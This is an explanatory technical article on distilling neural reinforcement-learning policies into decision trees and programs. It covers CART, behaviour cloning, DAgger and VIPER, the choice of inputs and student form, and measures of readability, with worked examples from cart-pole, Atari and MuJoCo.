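# Distilling neural reinforcement learning policies into decision trees and programs

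## What the task is and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent's rule for acting is a neural network with thousands or millions of numerical weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about what the agent will do by reading them. One response is distillation, which means training a decision tree, a short program or a formula to act as the trained network does. If the copy is small enough, a person can trace it by hand, change a line of it, and sometimes prove that it will never do a particular harmful thing.

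### States, rewards and policies

Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, a simulated balancing task, is simple enough to illustrate every term. A free hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and the agent keeps the pole upright by pushing the cart. The *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two *actions*, pushing left and pushing right, both with the same fixed force. It receives a *reward* of 1 at each time step. An episode starts with all four numbers at random values between −0.05 and 0.05, and it ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

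The *return* is the total reward of an episode. In cart-pole, it is the number of steps the pole stayed up, with a maximum of 500. Researchers often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number such as 0.99. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. Some policies give each action a probability and use those probabilities to pick one at random.

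Two functions measure how good a situation is under a given policy. The *value function* V gives the expected return from a state onward. The *Q-function* gives the expected return if the agent takes some particular action now and follows the policy afterwards:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

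Here R is the immediate reward and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state s′. The formulas differ only in the first action, so V(s) equals Q(s, π(s)).

Suppose that 300 steps remain, rewards are not discounted and the policy balances well. When the pole is nearly upright, Q is 300 for both actions, because the policy corrects a push in the wrong direction a moment later. When the pole is leaning right at just under 12 degrees, a push to the right may still save it, in which case Q is 300, but a push to the left ends the episode at once, so Q is 1. States like the second are called *critical states*, and much of the difficulty of copying a policy is due to their rarity.

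Reinforcement learning uses neural networks in two main ways. A deep Q-network estimates Q for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. Policy-gradient methods train a network that outputs the action probabilities directly. In both cases, the network tends to be large for the task. For example, the cart-pole network in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has 38,531 trainable parameters, while the task has four inputs and two possible actions.

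### The same policy as a tree and as a program

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state and ends in an action. The one below has three tests and four end points, called leaves. Positive angles mean the pole leans right. The thresholds are in radians and are illustrative.

```
               angular velocity > 0 ?
                /yes            \no
     angle > -0.02 ?         angle > 0.02 ?
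      /yes     \no            /yes     \no
    right      left         right      left
```

Written as a program, the rule reads:

```
if angular_velocity > 0:
    if angle > -0.02:  push right
    else:              push left
else:
    if angle > 0.02:   push right
    else:              push left
```

If the pole leans slightly right (angle 0.01) and is turning left (angular velocity −0.4), the answer to both tests is no and the cart goes left. That push accelerates the pole to the right, which slows its turn. The direction of the push depends only on the lean when the pole is far from upright, and on which way the pole is turning when it is close to upright. If the two lower tests used the same threshold, the first test would be unnecessary.

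Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cart-pole tree of this size and explained it path by path in much the same words. In the best of six training runs, four leaves were enough for a near-optimal return. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025), in *BASIL*, used an evolutionary search, with no network to copy, and in under four seconds found a simpler rule that earned the full 500. It pushes right if the angle exceeds −0.02 and the angular velocity exceeds −0.30, and otherwise pushes left. People can misread even a rule with two conditions, and the three researchers' own description is slightly wrong. They call the second condition a positive angular velocity, but it also holds when the pole is turning slowly to the left.

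For a formal definition, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, write the output of a tree at an inner node η as

$$T_\eta(x) = \mu_\eta(x)\,T_{\text{yes}}(x) + (1-\mu_\eta(x))\,T_{\text{no}}(x)$$

where μ is 1 if the chosen feature of *x* exceeds the node's threshold and 0 if it does not. A leaf returns its action. Since μ is only ever 0 or 1, exactly one branch counts, and a tiny change in a threshold either changes nothing or flips the answer for some states. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by many small adjustments, therefore has nothing to work with.

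### How CART grows a tree

The usual algorithm for building a decision tree is CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which dates from 1984. It needs a table of examples, which here are states labeled with actions. CART tries splitting the examples on every feature at every useful threshold, and keeps the split that best separates the actions. It repeats this search within each of the two resulting groups, and stops when a group contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. Each leaf outputs the most common action among its examples.

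"Best separates" has an exact meaning. A common score is the Gini impurity of a group,

$$1 - \sum_{k} p_k^2$$

where p_k is the share of examples with action *k*. Ten states, six with "right" and four with "left", have an impurity of 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. Say a test sends five of the "right" states one way and everything else the other way. The first group has impurity 0 and the second, with one "right" and four "left", has 0.32. Weighted by size, the average is 0.16, so the test has removed 0.32. CART picks the test that removes the most.

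CART is greedy, meaning that it chooses the best split at each step and never revises it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this among its method's limitations, since a sequence of locally best splits may not give the best tree. A textbook case where this fails is a rule such as "push right when exactly one of these two numbers is positive". If the examples are spread evenly, splitting either number at zero leaves two groups in which half the examples are "push right". The correct first split therefore shows no improvement, although two levels of splits would classify every example correctly.

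Greedy splitting can also add splits that don't change the tree's output. A group with 90 "right" and 10 "left" states might split into one of 60 to 0 and another of 30 to 10. The impurity falls, so CART accepts the split, but both leaves still output "right". Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, routinely merge such leaves, which shrinks the tree without changing any action. They also observed that a cart-pole tree keeps growing until it reaches the size limit, far past what the task needs.

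### Teacher, student and behaviour cloning

The trained network is the *teacher*, which many papers call the oracle or the expert. The tree, program or formula that copies it is the *student*, or surrogate. The simplest way to make the copy is *behaviour cloning*, which runs the teacher for many episodes, records every state it visits and the action it takes there, and trains CART or another supervised learner on these pairs without using rewards. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a classification problem in which the state is the input and the teacher's action is the label.

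Results on cart-pole vary widely. Ringer and Tokic fitted a tree to a large set of a teacher's state-action pairs, and the teacher scored 500 and the tree 488 on average. They could then prune a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without losing performance. Silva and colleagues also fitted an ordinary tree to pairs from their best model, using the same software library, but it scored only 66.3. The two experiments used different teachers and different data, so no single cause accounts for the whole gap.

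One well-known cause, which Milani and colleagues point out, is that a cloned policy learns only from situations that came up while the expert was acting. A good cart-pole teacher keeps the pole close to upright, so the training data contain few examples of a pole tilting far. When the student makes a small mistake, the pole tilts further than it ever did for the teacher. The student then has to act in states for which it has seen almost no examples, which makes another mistake more likely. The usual remedy is to collect states that the student visits and label them with the teacher's actions.

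### Replacing the network or explaining it

A student can serve two purposes, which the literature often fails to distinguish. It can *replace* the network, which is then switched off while the tree pushes the cart. Or it can *explain* the network, which stays in charge while an engineer or an auditor consults the tree as a description of it. Vos and Verwer explicitly want trees that replace neural networks. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) has the second aim, a surrogate that is both transparent and faithful to the decisions of a pre-trained expert.

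Replacing the network and explaining it call for different tests. A replacement succeeds if it earns enough return, and it hardly matters whether it takes the same actions as the teacher. *Return parity* means that the student earns about as much return as the teacher. An explanation has to match the network, which is usually measured by *action agreement*, the share of states, drawn from a stated distribution, in which student and teacher choose the same action. Papers often call this fidelity. In an explanation, each disagreement is a false claim about the network, even if it barely reduces the return.

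A student can perform as well as its teacher without closely matching its decisions, or the reverse. A cart-pole tree could agree with its network in only eleven states out of twelve and still keep the pole up for all 500 steps of every episode. It could then replace the network with no loss of performance, but it would be wrong about what the network does in one state out of twelve. On a simulated moon landing, Ringer and Tokic measured an average return of 149 for the teacher and 233 for the tree. The tree is the better controller, but a gap that large suggests it may be a poor guide to how the network lands. Conversely, a student that matches its teacher in 99 states out of 100 still drops the pole if the hundredth is a critical one.

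Some researchers now publish both return and action agreement. *ReShap* (2026), for example, supplements its comparison of returns with action agreement for trees and two kinds of regression model. It also leaves out one kind of student in two Atari games because the teacher's recorded play contained only one action, which would make high agreement easy to achieve.

Surveys of the field do not always separate explaining a network from replacing it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) counts 34 works that build a surrogate and 54 that learn a readable policy from the start. It defines a surrogate as a substitute for the opaque policy, then says its use is to understand the agent, which covers both purposes. It classifies programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, a method that searches for programs with a network as guide, as a surrogate method. *Explainable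 Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) had placed the same method among policies that are interpretable in themselves. Both choices are defensible, since the program imitates a network and can also run without it. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, who founded a workshop on the subject, still listed the difference between explainability and interpretability as an open question.

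Milani and colleagues object to using distillation to explain a neural policy. They write that methods of this kind can reach reasonable performance and fidelity, but explain the approximation rather than the original policy. This objection doesn't apply when the distilled policy replaces the original, because the approximation is then the policy in use.

### Origins

Training a simple model on the outputs of a complicated one is an older idea than deep reinforcement learning. In 2006 Rich Caruana and his collaborators introduced *model compression*, in which they trained one compact model to reproduce the predictions of an ensemble, a large set of models that vote on each answer. They wanted a model that was easier to deploy and did not expect anyone to read it. The name *distillation* dates from 2015, when a variant of the technique transferred the knowledge of an ensemble of neural networks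 to a single network. Between those dates, researchers found that shallow networks trained on a deep network's outputs could sometimes match it, although they did worse when trained on the original data. The deep network's advantage seemed to be that it was easier to train, and a simpler model could represent the function it had learned.

That observation motivates distilling a policy into a tree. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) presented a cart-pole controller as a decision tree and included a questionnaire that asked people which way the tree would push in a given state and whether it treated left and right symmetrically. Two 2018 papers then set the direction of the field. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced VIPER, which fits a tree by imitation and gives extra weight to critical states. In *Programmatically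 Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues wrote the policy in a small programming language and used a neural network to guide the search for a good program.

Both groups meant the student to replace the network, but they wanted different things from it. Verma and colleagues wanted a policy people could read, and accepted that their car-racing programs performed worse than the networks. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove properties such as stability. Their trees had up to a thousand nodes, few enough for a solver to check but far too many for a person to take in.

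## Choosing the inputs, the kind of student and its size

Before fitting a student, the designer chooses which quantities it can use, what form its tests and outputs take, and how large it can grow. These choices limit how closely the student can match its teacher. The *representation gap* is the difference between the teacher's behaviour and the closest behaviour that the student's form can express, and neither better training nor more data can close it.

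### Inputs that a person can name

In cart-pole, the agent receives four named quantities, but in an Atari game it usually receives pictures. The Atari teachers in *ReShap* receive the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. A tree could test these one at a time, but "pixel 3,071 is brighter than 0.4" means nothing to a reader. In *Pong*, the tree would also need separate tests for every place the ball might be.

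Most researchers therefore replace the picture with a list of objects. The software package OCAtari reads the objects' positions from the game's memory. For *Pong*, the list contains the horizontal and vertical positions of the ball and the two paddles. INTERPRETER, the distillation method of *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, uses these lists and adds each object's previous position. Outside an emulator, object positions can't be read from memory, so a trained network has to find the objects in the image. The tree then describes only how the policy chooses actions once the objects have been found.

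A student cannot react to anything missing from its list of inputs. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the player has to surface before the oxygen runs out. If the list omits the oxygen bar, no tree of any size can surface in response to low oxygen. Object detectors may also treat the maze walls in *Ms. Pac-Man* as background, although the player has to steer around them. The INTERPRETER paper gives both examples and describes choosing symbols as a hard problem in general.

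Positions may also be the wrong terms for explaining a policy. A person explaining *Pong* would talk about how far the ball is from the paddle and where it is heading. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) splits the policy into successive stages that a person can inspect, including an intermediate one for relations between objects. Its *Pong* rules refer to distances and projected trajectories. This takes more preparation, because people or a language model must define the relations and narrow down the possible rules.

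*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) uses concepts in distillation. A concept is a property that people have a word for, such as "a ghost is near". In the usual design, one part of the model predicts the concepts from the raw input, and a second part picks the action from the concepts alone. This generally requires labeled examples of each concept. If the "ghost is near" detector actually responds to something else, a rule that uses it will mislead the reader.

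*ReShap* uses inputs that have no names. Its tree tests 16 numbers that a convolutional network, the standard kind for images, compresses from the frames. In one *Ms. Pac-Man* state, the tree picks action 7 because feature 13 is above its threshold (6.81 against 0.81) and features 7 and 11 are below theirs (0.00 against 1.97 and 11.71 against 20.08). The teacher took action 7 in 99.7% of the 76,141 recorded states that end in the same leaf. These comparisons are easy to follow, but they don't show whether Ms. Pac-Man was fleeing a ghost or chasing a pellet. When the researchers asked a language model to explain the decision in terms of the game, it only repeated that one feature was above its threshold and two were below.

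*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) has the same problem. It reports that feature 12 contributes most to one *Ms. Pac-Man* agent's choices and feature 11 to another's. When each agent has trained its own network, the feature numbers also can't be compared between agents, because feature 12 may respond to different things in each.

*ReShap*'s own results for LunarLander, a simulated moon landing, show the difference. The inputs there are eight quantities, such as vertical velocity, angle and leg contact. One path through the tree amounts to a rule that the main engine fires if the lander is descending faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02. An engineer can understand and dispute that rule. The researchers list the loss of meaning in their Atari features as a limitation, and hope that models trained on both images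 and text will help fix it.

### Why slanted boundaries need many axis-aligned tests

With named inputs in hand, the next decision is what a test may do with them. Let *b* be the height of the ball in *Pong* and *p* the height of the paddle, both between 0 and 1, and suppose the teacher moves up whenever *b* is greater than *p*. An *oblique tree*, whose tests compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, needs a single test: b − p > 0. An *axis-aligned tree* compares one feature at a time with a constant. It has to find out roughly how high the paddle is, and then check whether the ball is above that height:

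```
if p < 0.25:    up if b > 0.125, else down
elif p < 0.50:  up if b > 0.375, else down
elif p < 0.75:  up if b > 0.625, else down
else:           up if b > 0.875, else down
```

On a plot of *b* against *p*, the teacher's boundary is a diagonal line and the tree's is a staircase with four steps. The tree has seven tests and eight leaves. If all combinations of heights are equally common, it is wrong in one state out of 16, always when the ball is nearly level with the paddle. A staircase with *k* equal steps needs 2*k* leaves and is wrong in 1/(4*k*) of states. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many leaves, and reducing it to 1% takes 50.

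CART compares only one feature with a threshold at each split, so INTERPRETER adds the difference between every pair of inputs as extra features. A split can then test the paddle's height minus the ball's. It can also test an object's speed, which is its current position minus its previous one.

Taking the difference between every pair of inputs adds many features, n(n − 1)/2 for *n* inputs. *Seaquest* has 172 inputs and so 14,706 differences, and in the largest games the program ran out of memory. INTERPRETER therefore first removes inputs that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in *Pong*. This leaves 54 inputs in *Seaquest*, with 1,431 differences. In *Tennis* it removes none of the 16 inputs.

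### What small oblique trees earned

INTERPRETER's node counts include both tests and leaves, so a tree with 16 nodes has about eight leaves and one with 64 has about 32. Each run fits ten trees on a growing set of states and keeps the one with the highest return. At 16 nodes, students could beat their teachers on cart-pole and similar control tasks, and in *Asterix*, *Pong* and *Space Invaders*. At 64 nodes, they matched or beat the teacher in six of eight Atari games. Axis-aligned trees fitted without the differences did not come close to the teacher in any of the Atari games, even with many nodes. Giving extra weight to critical states had little effect.

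Among robots simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo, 64-node trees matched the teacher on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but could not control Walker2d or Hopper, the two that can fall over. In *Tennis*, no tree of up to 64 nodes matched the teacher. The researchers then fitted one 32-node tree for play above the net and another for play below it, and chose between them with a single test on the two players' positions. This combination beat the ordinary 64-node tree. It is equivalent to a single 65-node tree, and the test that joins the halves was among the features CART could have used, so at least part of the failure came from how the tree was trained rather than from its size or form.

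The researchers argue that differences are easy to understand because they represent distances, which is true of the ball and the paddle. But INTERPRETER includes every pair, and CART takes whichever separates the actions best, so it can choose differences that aren't distances. For example, their published *Seaquest* program contains a test on a shark's vertical position minus a submarine's earlier horizontal position.

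Their farming example has a similar flaw. INTERPRETER copied a human expert's rule for fertilizing maize in a crop simulator and agreed with it 100% of the time. As the researchers describe it, the expert's rule was essentially a calendar, with fertilizer amounts of 27, 35 and 54 on days 39, 45 and 80 after sowing. Each of the tree's five tests instead subtracts another quantity from a nitrogen level. Two subtract the days since planting, and the other three subtract the grain weight, the maize growth and the biomass. An agronomist confirmed that these features made sense, but someone reading the program would be unlikely to guess that the original rule was based on three dates.

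### Continuous actions

A leaf with one fixed action suits a game with a few buttons. A robot's motor accepts any force within a range, and a tree with fixed outputs has to approximate a smoothly changing force with another staircase. Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026), in *ORCAID*, put a linear formula in each leaf, so that a path through the tree reads

$$\text{if } w_1 \cdot x \le b_1 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } w_k \cdot x \le b_k, \text{ then } a = Bx + c$$

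where *x* is the state, *a* is the list of forces, and the other letters are fitted numbers. The weights *w* can take any value, which makes these tests more general than INTERPRETER's differences.

ORCAID judges a possible split by fitting a linear regression to the states on each side and adding up the squared errors, weighted by the number of states. Because there are far too many slanted splits to test them all, it tries random planes through recorded states and keeps the best one. If the error is still too large, it improves the plane with an evolutionary search. It then deletes inputs from a leaf's formula if their coefficients are tiny or if the formula does almost as well without them, and merges neighbouring regions. On nine control tasks, the resulting models were smaller than those of earlier methods and matched the teacher more closely.

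Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure size by counting parameters. Counting leaves would be misleading when they contain linear formulas. HalfCheetah has 17 inputs and six motors, so a leaf with fixed outputs contains six numbers, while one with a full linear formula for each motor contains 108. Ten of these linear leaves are more to read than a hundred fixed ones, unless the deletion step removes most of the coefficients.

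### Teachers with memory

Some teachers base their actions on more than the current input. A single list of positions in *Pong* doesn't show which way the ball is moving, but a teacher that sees four frames can work it out. INTERPRETER includes previous positions in the tree's inputs, so the tree has the same information without needing a memory.

That remedy works when the relevant history is a step or two long. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, can act on something it saw hundreds of steps ago. Two different histories may then lead to the same current input *x* but to different actions. A memoryless student has to give one answer for both, so on a fixed set of recorded states, its action agreement with the teacher cannot exceed

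$$\sum_x P(x)\,\max_a P(a \mid x)$$

where P(x) is how often the input occurs and P(a | x) is the share of those occasions on which the teacher takes action *a*. If the teacher goes left 70% of the time on seeing a certain input, and right otherwise, the student can be correct at most 70% of the time there. A bigger tree doesn't help. The student needs either inputs that summarize the past or a memory of its own. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues treat explanations of policies with memory as a separate line of work, and restrict ORCAID to actions that depend on the current state.

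### How large the tree should be

Return tends to fall as a tree shrinks, though not at a steady rate. Ringer and Tokic let their trees grow to 1,024 leaves before pruning them. On Swimmer, the tree and its teacher both averaged 355. On HalfCheetah, the tree averaged 5,023 and the teacher 8,898, and on Walker2d, the tree averaged 1,815 and the teacher 3,917. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit on leaves was too low for these two robots, but this is doubtful for HalfCheetah, where an INTERPRETER tree with 64 nodes matched its teacher. The difference is probably due in part to training, because Ringer and Tokic used behaviour cloning, whereas INTERPRETER kept adding states that its own trees had reached to the training data.

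Their pruning method removes the branches that the policy visits least. Some rarely visited branches handle critical states, so the method runs the policy again after each cut and restores the branches if the return has dropped too far. In most tasks, the return held up for a while and then fell sharply. On the version of LunarLander with continuous actions, however, it went down and came back up:

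| Leaves | Average return | Share of the teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |

Returns varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 91 to 150, so some of this is noise. Still, it would have been a mistake to stop at 126 leaves, assuming that any smaller tree must be worse.

A paper's diagram may also show a smaller tree than the one evaluated. *ReShap* shows its trees cut off at three levels to keep them legible, but it reports the returns of the full trees.

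### The trade-off between reward and readability

Leaf counts can't be used to compare a tree with a formula or a small network. The INTERPRETER paper tried measuring the time a policy takes to compute an action, reasoning that a policy requiring more computation is harder for a person to work through. But the same tree can run at very different speeds without becoming any easier to understand. A 64-node tree took 236 microseconds per decision when run by a standard machine-learning library, and about 8 when written out as plain Python, according to the task-by-task timings. (The paper's text gives 79, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.)

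Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues dealt with this in a much larger 2025 study, *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They trained about 40,000 students of four kinds: linear formulas, axis-aligned trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. They then unfolded every student into plain Python, writing out each multiplication, addition and comparison as an ordinary line of code. A network normally runs fast because a software library carries out its many multiplications together. The unfolded program does them one after another, as a person would have to.

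The study used two proxies for readability, the running time of the unfolded program and its size in bytes. A policy can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a tree with a thousand leaves is very long when written out, but it runs fast if it needs only ten tests to reach a decision, as it may. Running time is therefore closer to the effort of following one decision, and size to the effort of understanding the whole policy. A small network is slow for its size because every decision uses all of it. A network with eight inputs, 16 hidden units and four actions, which might suit LunarLander, performs 192 multiplications per decision.

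No kind of student had the best combination of reward and readability on every task. A tree did best on *Pong*, a small network did best on LunarLander, and none of the students solved *Seaquest*. Some simpler students earned more reward than complicated ones. These results are a reason to fit and compare several kinds of student in a new project, especially since INTERPRETER needs only a few minutes per tree once the teacher exists.

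INTERPRETER's good scores on Atari are relative to the teacher's, so they don't conflict with the *Seaquest* result. The *Seaquest* teacher spent its time fighting sharks rather than rescuing divers, and a student can match a teacher like that without playing the game well.

### Whether these measures capture understanding

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues found that their two measures rank the kinds of student much as earlier studies with human participants had, which is some evidence that the measures are useful for comparing kinds. They are much weaker evidence of how readable a particular policy is, because neither depends on what the inputs mean. Replacing "vertical velocity" with "F4" throughout a LunarLander program would make it smaller without changing its speed, so the program would count as slightly more readable. Ringer and Tokic have a similar doubt about their own leaf counts,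 noting that people may find a larger tree easier to read than a smaller one if its attributes are clearer.

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, propose a test that comes closer to measuring comprehension. One language model describes the program in plain English, and a second tries to rebuild the program from the description alone. The score, called LINT, is the similarity between the original and the rebuilt program. To check the score, they used obfuscated programs, which do the same thing as the originals but are written to be harder to follow. They assumed the obfuscated versions were less interpretable, and the scores agreed.

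LINT can usefully give a low score to a program that is short but convoluted. It probably wouldn't penalize unnamed inputs, though, because a rule like "if feature 13 is above 0.81" is easy to describe and rebuild. A language model might also recognize the game and fill in what a sensible player would do. INTERPRETER's developers raise this worry about language-model explanations in general, and it applies to LINT whenever the second model can guess the task.

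In a user study of INTERPRETER, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated *Pong* policies from four methods on scales from 0 to 10. They gave INTERPRETER's program the highest scores for explainability, interpretability and trust, but they had been told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, so their ratings mostly reflect first impressions. One of the rival policies combined 24 recent object positions into squared and cubed sums, which shows that named inputs alone don't make a policy readable.

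In *ReShap*'s study, fifty people received feature values from *Ms. Pac-Man* and had to work out which action the tree would choose, while the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and trust. The published questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, some of them above 20,000. The published tree begins by testing whether feature 13 passes a threshold of 0.81, so nobody could answer the questions from it, and the participants apparently saw a different tree. Even with the right tree, a person could answer every question by comparing numbers, without learning anything about how the agent plays.

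## Fitting a tree by imitation: DAgger and VIPER

Once the designer has chosen the inputs, the form of the tests and the size limit, CART needs training examples. Behaviour cloning takes them all from the teacher's episodes. DAgger adds states that the student reaches when following its own policy, and VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose more reward.

### Why the teacher's own episodes are not enough

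Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed the weakness of behaviour cloning in two video games. In *Super Tux Kart*, a person steered a kart around a floating track, and a linear controller learned to reproduce the steering from the image. Training on more laps did not make the controller fall off less often, because the laps were nearly all alike and included few examples of recovering from a mistake. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The student often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert was never in.

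The possible damage grows quickly with the length of the task. Say an episode has *T* steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and *J* is the expected total cost. If the student disagrees with the teacher in a share ε of the states that the teacher visits, then

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square arises because the student has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and that mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it goes wrong at every remaining step. In cart-pole with 500 steps and one error per thousand states, the bound allows a loss of 250 steps, or half the episode. This is a worst case, but in some problems the loss does grow with the square of *T*.

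### DAgger

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, fits its first student by behaviour cloning. The student then plays, and the teacher labels every state the student visits with the action the teacher would have taken there. DAgger adds these examples to the earlier ones and trains a new student on all of them. After a set number of rounds, it keeps the student that does best in validation. Labels are easy to get when the teacher is a network, because it can supply an action for any state.

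In the kart game, the student almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and after fifteen it never did. Ross and colleagues also tried letting the expert take some of the actions during data collection, with a probability that halved each round. In the Mario game, this raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long. They suspect that without the expert's help, the early students got stuck in one place for so long that the data filled up with near-copies of the same state.

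For DAgger, the bound becomes

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can worsen performance if the teacher takes over straight afterwards, and O(1) is a term that doesn't grow with *T*. The error ε_N is the lowest average error that any one student of the chosen form could achieve on the states collected over all *N* rounds. If the form is too simple for the task, ε_N stays high however much data DAgger collects, which is the representation gap again.

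If the teacher can repair any mistake while losing only five steps, *u* is 5. With the same error rate of one in a thousand, the cart-pole student loses about 2.5 steps instead of 250. But no teacher can repair a wrong push in a critical state. In tasks with such states, *u* can be as large as *T*, which makes DAgger's bound no better than behaviour cloning's.

### VIPER line by line

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although the teacher's Q-function contains an estimate of what each one costs. VIPER, the method of Bastani and colleagues, uses that estimate to decide which examples CART should see most often:

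```
data = empty
student = teacher
repeat N times:
    run the student for M episodes and record the states
    label each state with the teacher's action
    add the labeled states to data
    sample = draw from data in proportion to V(s) - min Q(s,a)
    student = a new tree, fitted to sample by CART
return the best of the N trees in cross-validation
```

In the first round, the teacher acts in place of the student, so the first batch of data is the same as in behaviour cloning. On *Pong*, the researchers ran 80 rounds of ten episodes each. VIPER differs from DAgger only in the line of the algorithm that draws the sample.

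The weight in that line comes from the cost of a mistake. If the student takes action *a* in state *s* and the teacher acts from then on, the expected loss is V(s) − Q(s, a). Nobody knows before fitting which wrong action the tree might choose, so VIPER assumes the worst one:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

In a state whose two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9.5, the teacher picks the better action, so V is 10 and the weight is 0.5. In another state, the Q-values are 10 and 0, so the weight is 10. VIPER draws the second state 20 times as often as the first.

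This changes what a leaf outputs. Suppose a leaf contains 15 states of the first kind, all labeled "left", and one of the second kind, labeled "right". Ordinary CART outputs "left" by 15 votes to one and loses 10. After resampling, "right" has a weight of 10 against 7.5 for "left", so the leaf outputs "right" and loses only 7.5. With two actions, the weighted vote always picks the action with the smaller total loss.

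A teacher trained by a policy-gradient method usually has no Q-function, so VIPER uses the logarithm of each action's probability as the Q-value. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) compares its own method with a different adaptation of VIPER, which weights a state by the gap between the network's two highest action scores. For probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the original formula gives a weight of 3.9 and the adaptation gives 0.02, so two trees labeled "VIPER" can come from very different samples. Both formulas also measure differences in the network's action probabilities, which may not match how much return a mistake would lose. For example, a network can give very different probabilities to two actions that earn the same return.

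### The guarantee, and why it does not cover CART

The weight rests on an exact identity. Let V and Q be the teacher's functions, and let the student play an episode, visiting states s_0, s_1 and so on. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(V(s_t) - Q(s_t,a_t)\big)\right] = V(s_0) - V^{\text{student}}(s_0)$$

The losses from the student's individual mistakes add up to the return it loses over the whole episode. Q(s_t, a_t) is the expected reward at step *t* plus the expected value of the next state, so each term is V(s_t) minus the reward minus V(s_{t+1}). In the sum, every V after the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves V(s_0) minus the student's total reward. The identity holds only for the states that the student visits, which is another reason to collect them.

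From this, Bastani and colleagues derive a bound for Q-DAgger, the general algorithm behind VIPER:

$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$$

The formula no longer contains the factor *u*, but ε_N is now a weighted error, so it still reflects the harm done by mistakes in critical states. Suppose a cart-pole student errs in one state per thousand, and only where the weight is 0.5. Its weighted error is 0.0005, so over 500 steps the main term of the bound is a quarter of a step. DAgger's bound treats every error as the worst possible one and gives 250 steps. Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a student that almost always agrees with its teacher earns no reward.

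Neither bound strictly applies to decision trees. The proofs assume a no-regret learner, one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single student in hindsight. Such learners exist when the loss is convex, meaning roughly that any path downhill leads to the lowest point, as it can be for a linear controller. A tree's loss jumps whenever a threshold passes a recorded state, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that no online learning algorithm for trees has the no-regret guarantee.

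The theorem also requires an impractical number of rounds, which grows with T² times the square of the largest weight. In a 200-step version of cart-pole where the worst mistake loses 200 in reward, that product is 1.6 billion, compared with the 80 rounds used for *Pong*. The case for VIPER therefore depends on experiments.

### VIPER's results

For *Pong*, the tree received a handful of numbers, such as the position and velocity of the ball, in place of the picture. Scores range from −21 to 21, and the teacher, a deep Q-network, always scored 21. Bastani and colleagues fitted trees with depth limits from 4 to 16 and recorded the smallest one that reached each score:

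| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

They think the likely reason is that VIPER concentrates on getting critical states right. VIPER's tree needed 642 more nodes to gain the last point, so a project that can accept a score of 20 can use a much smaller tree.

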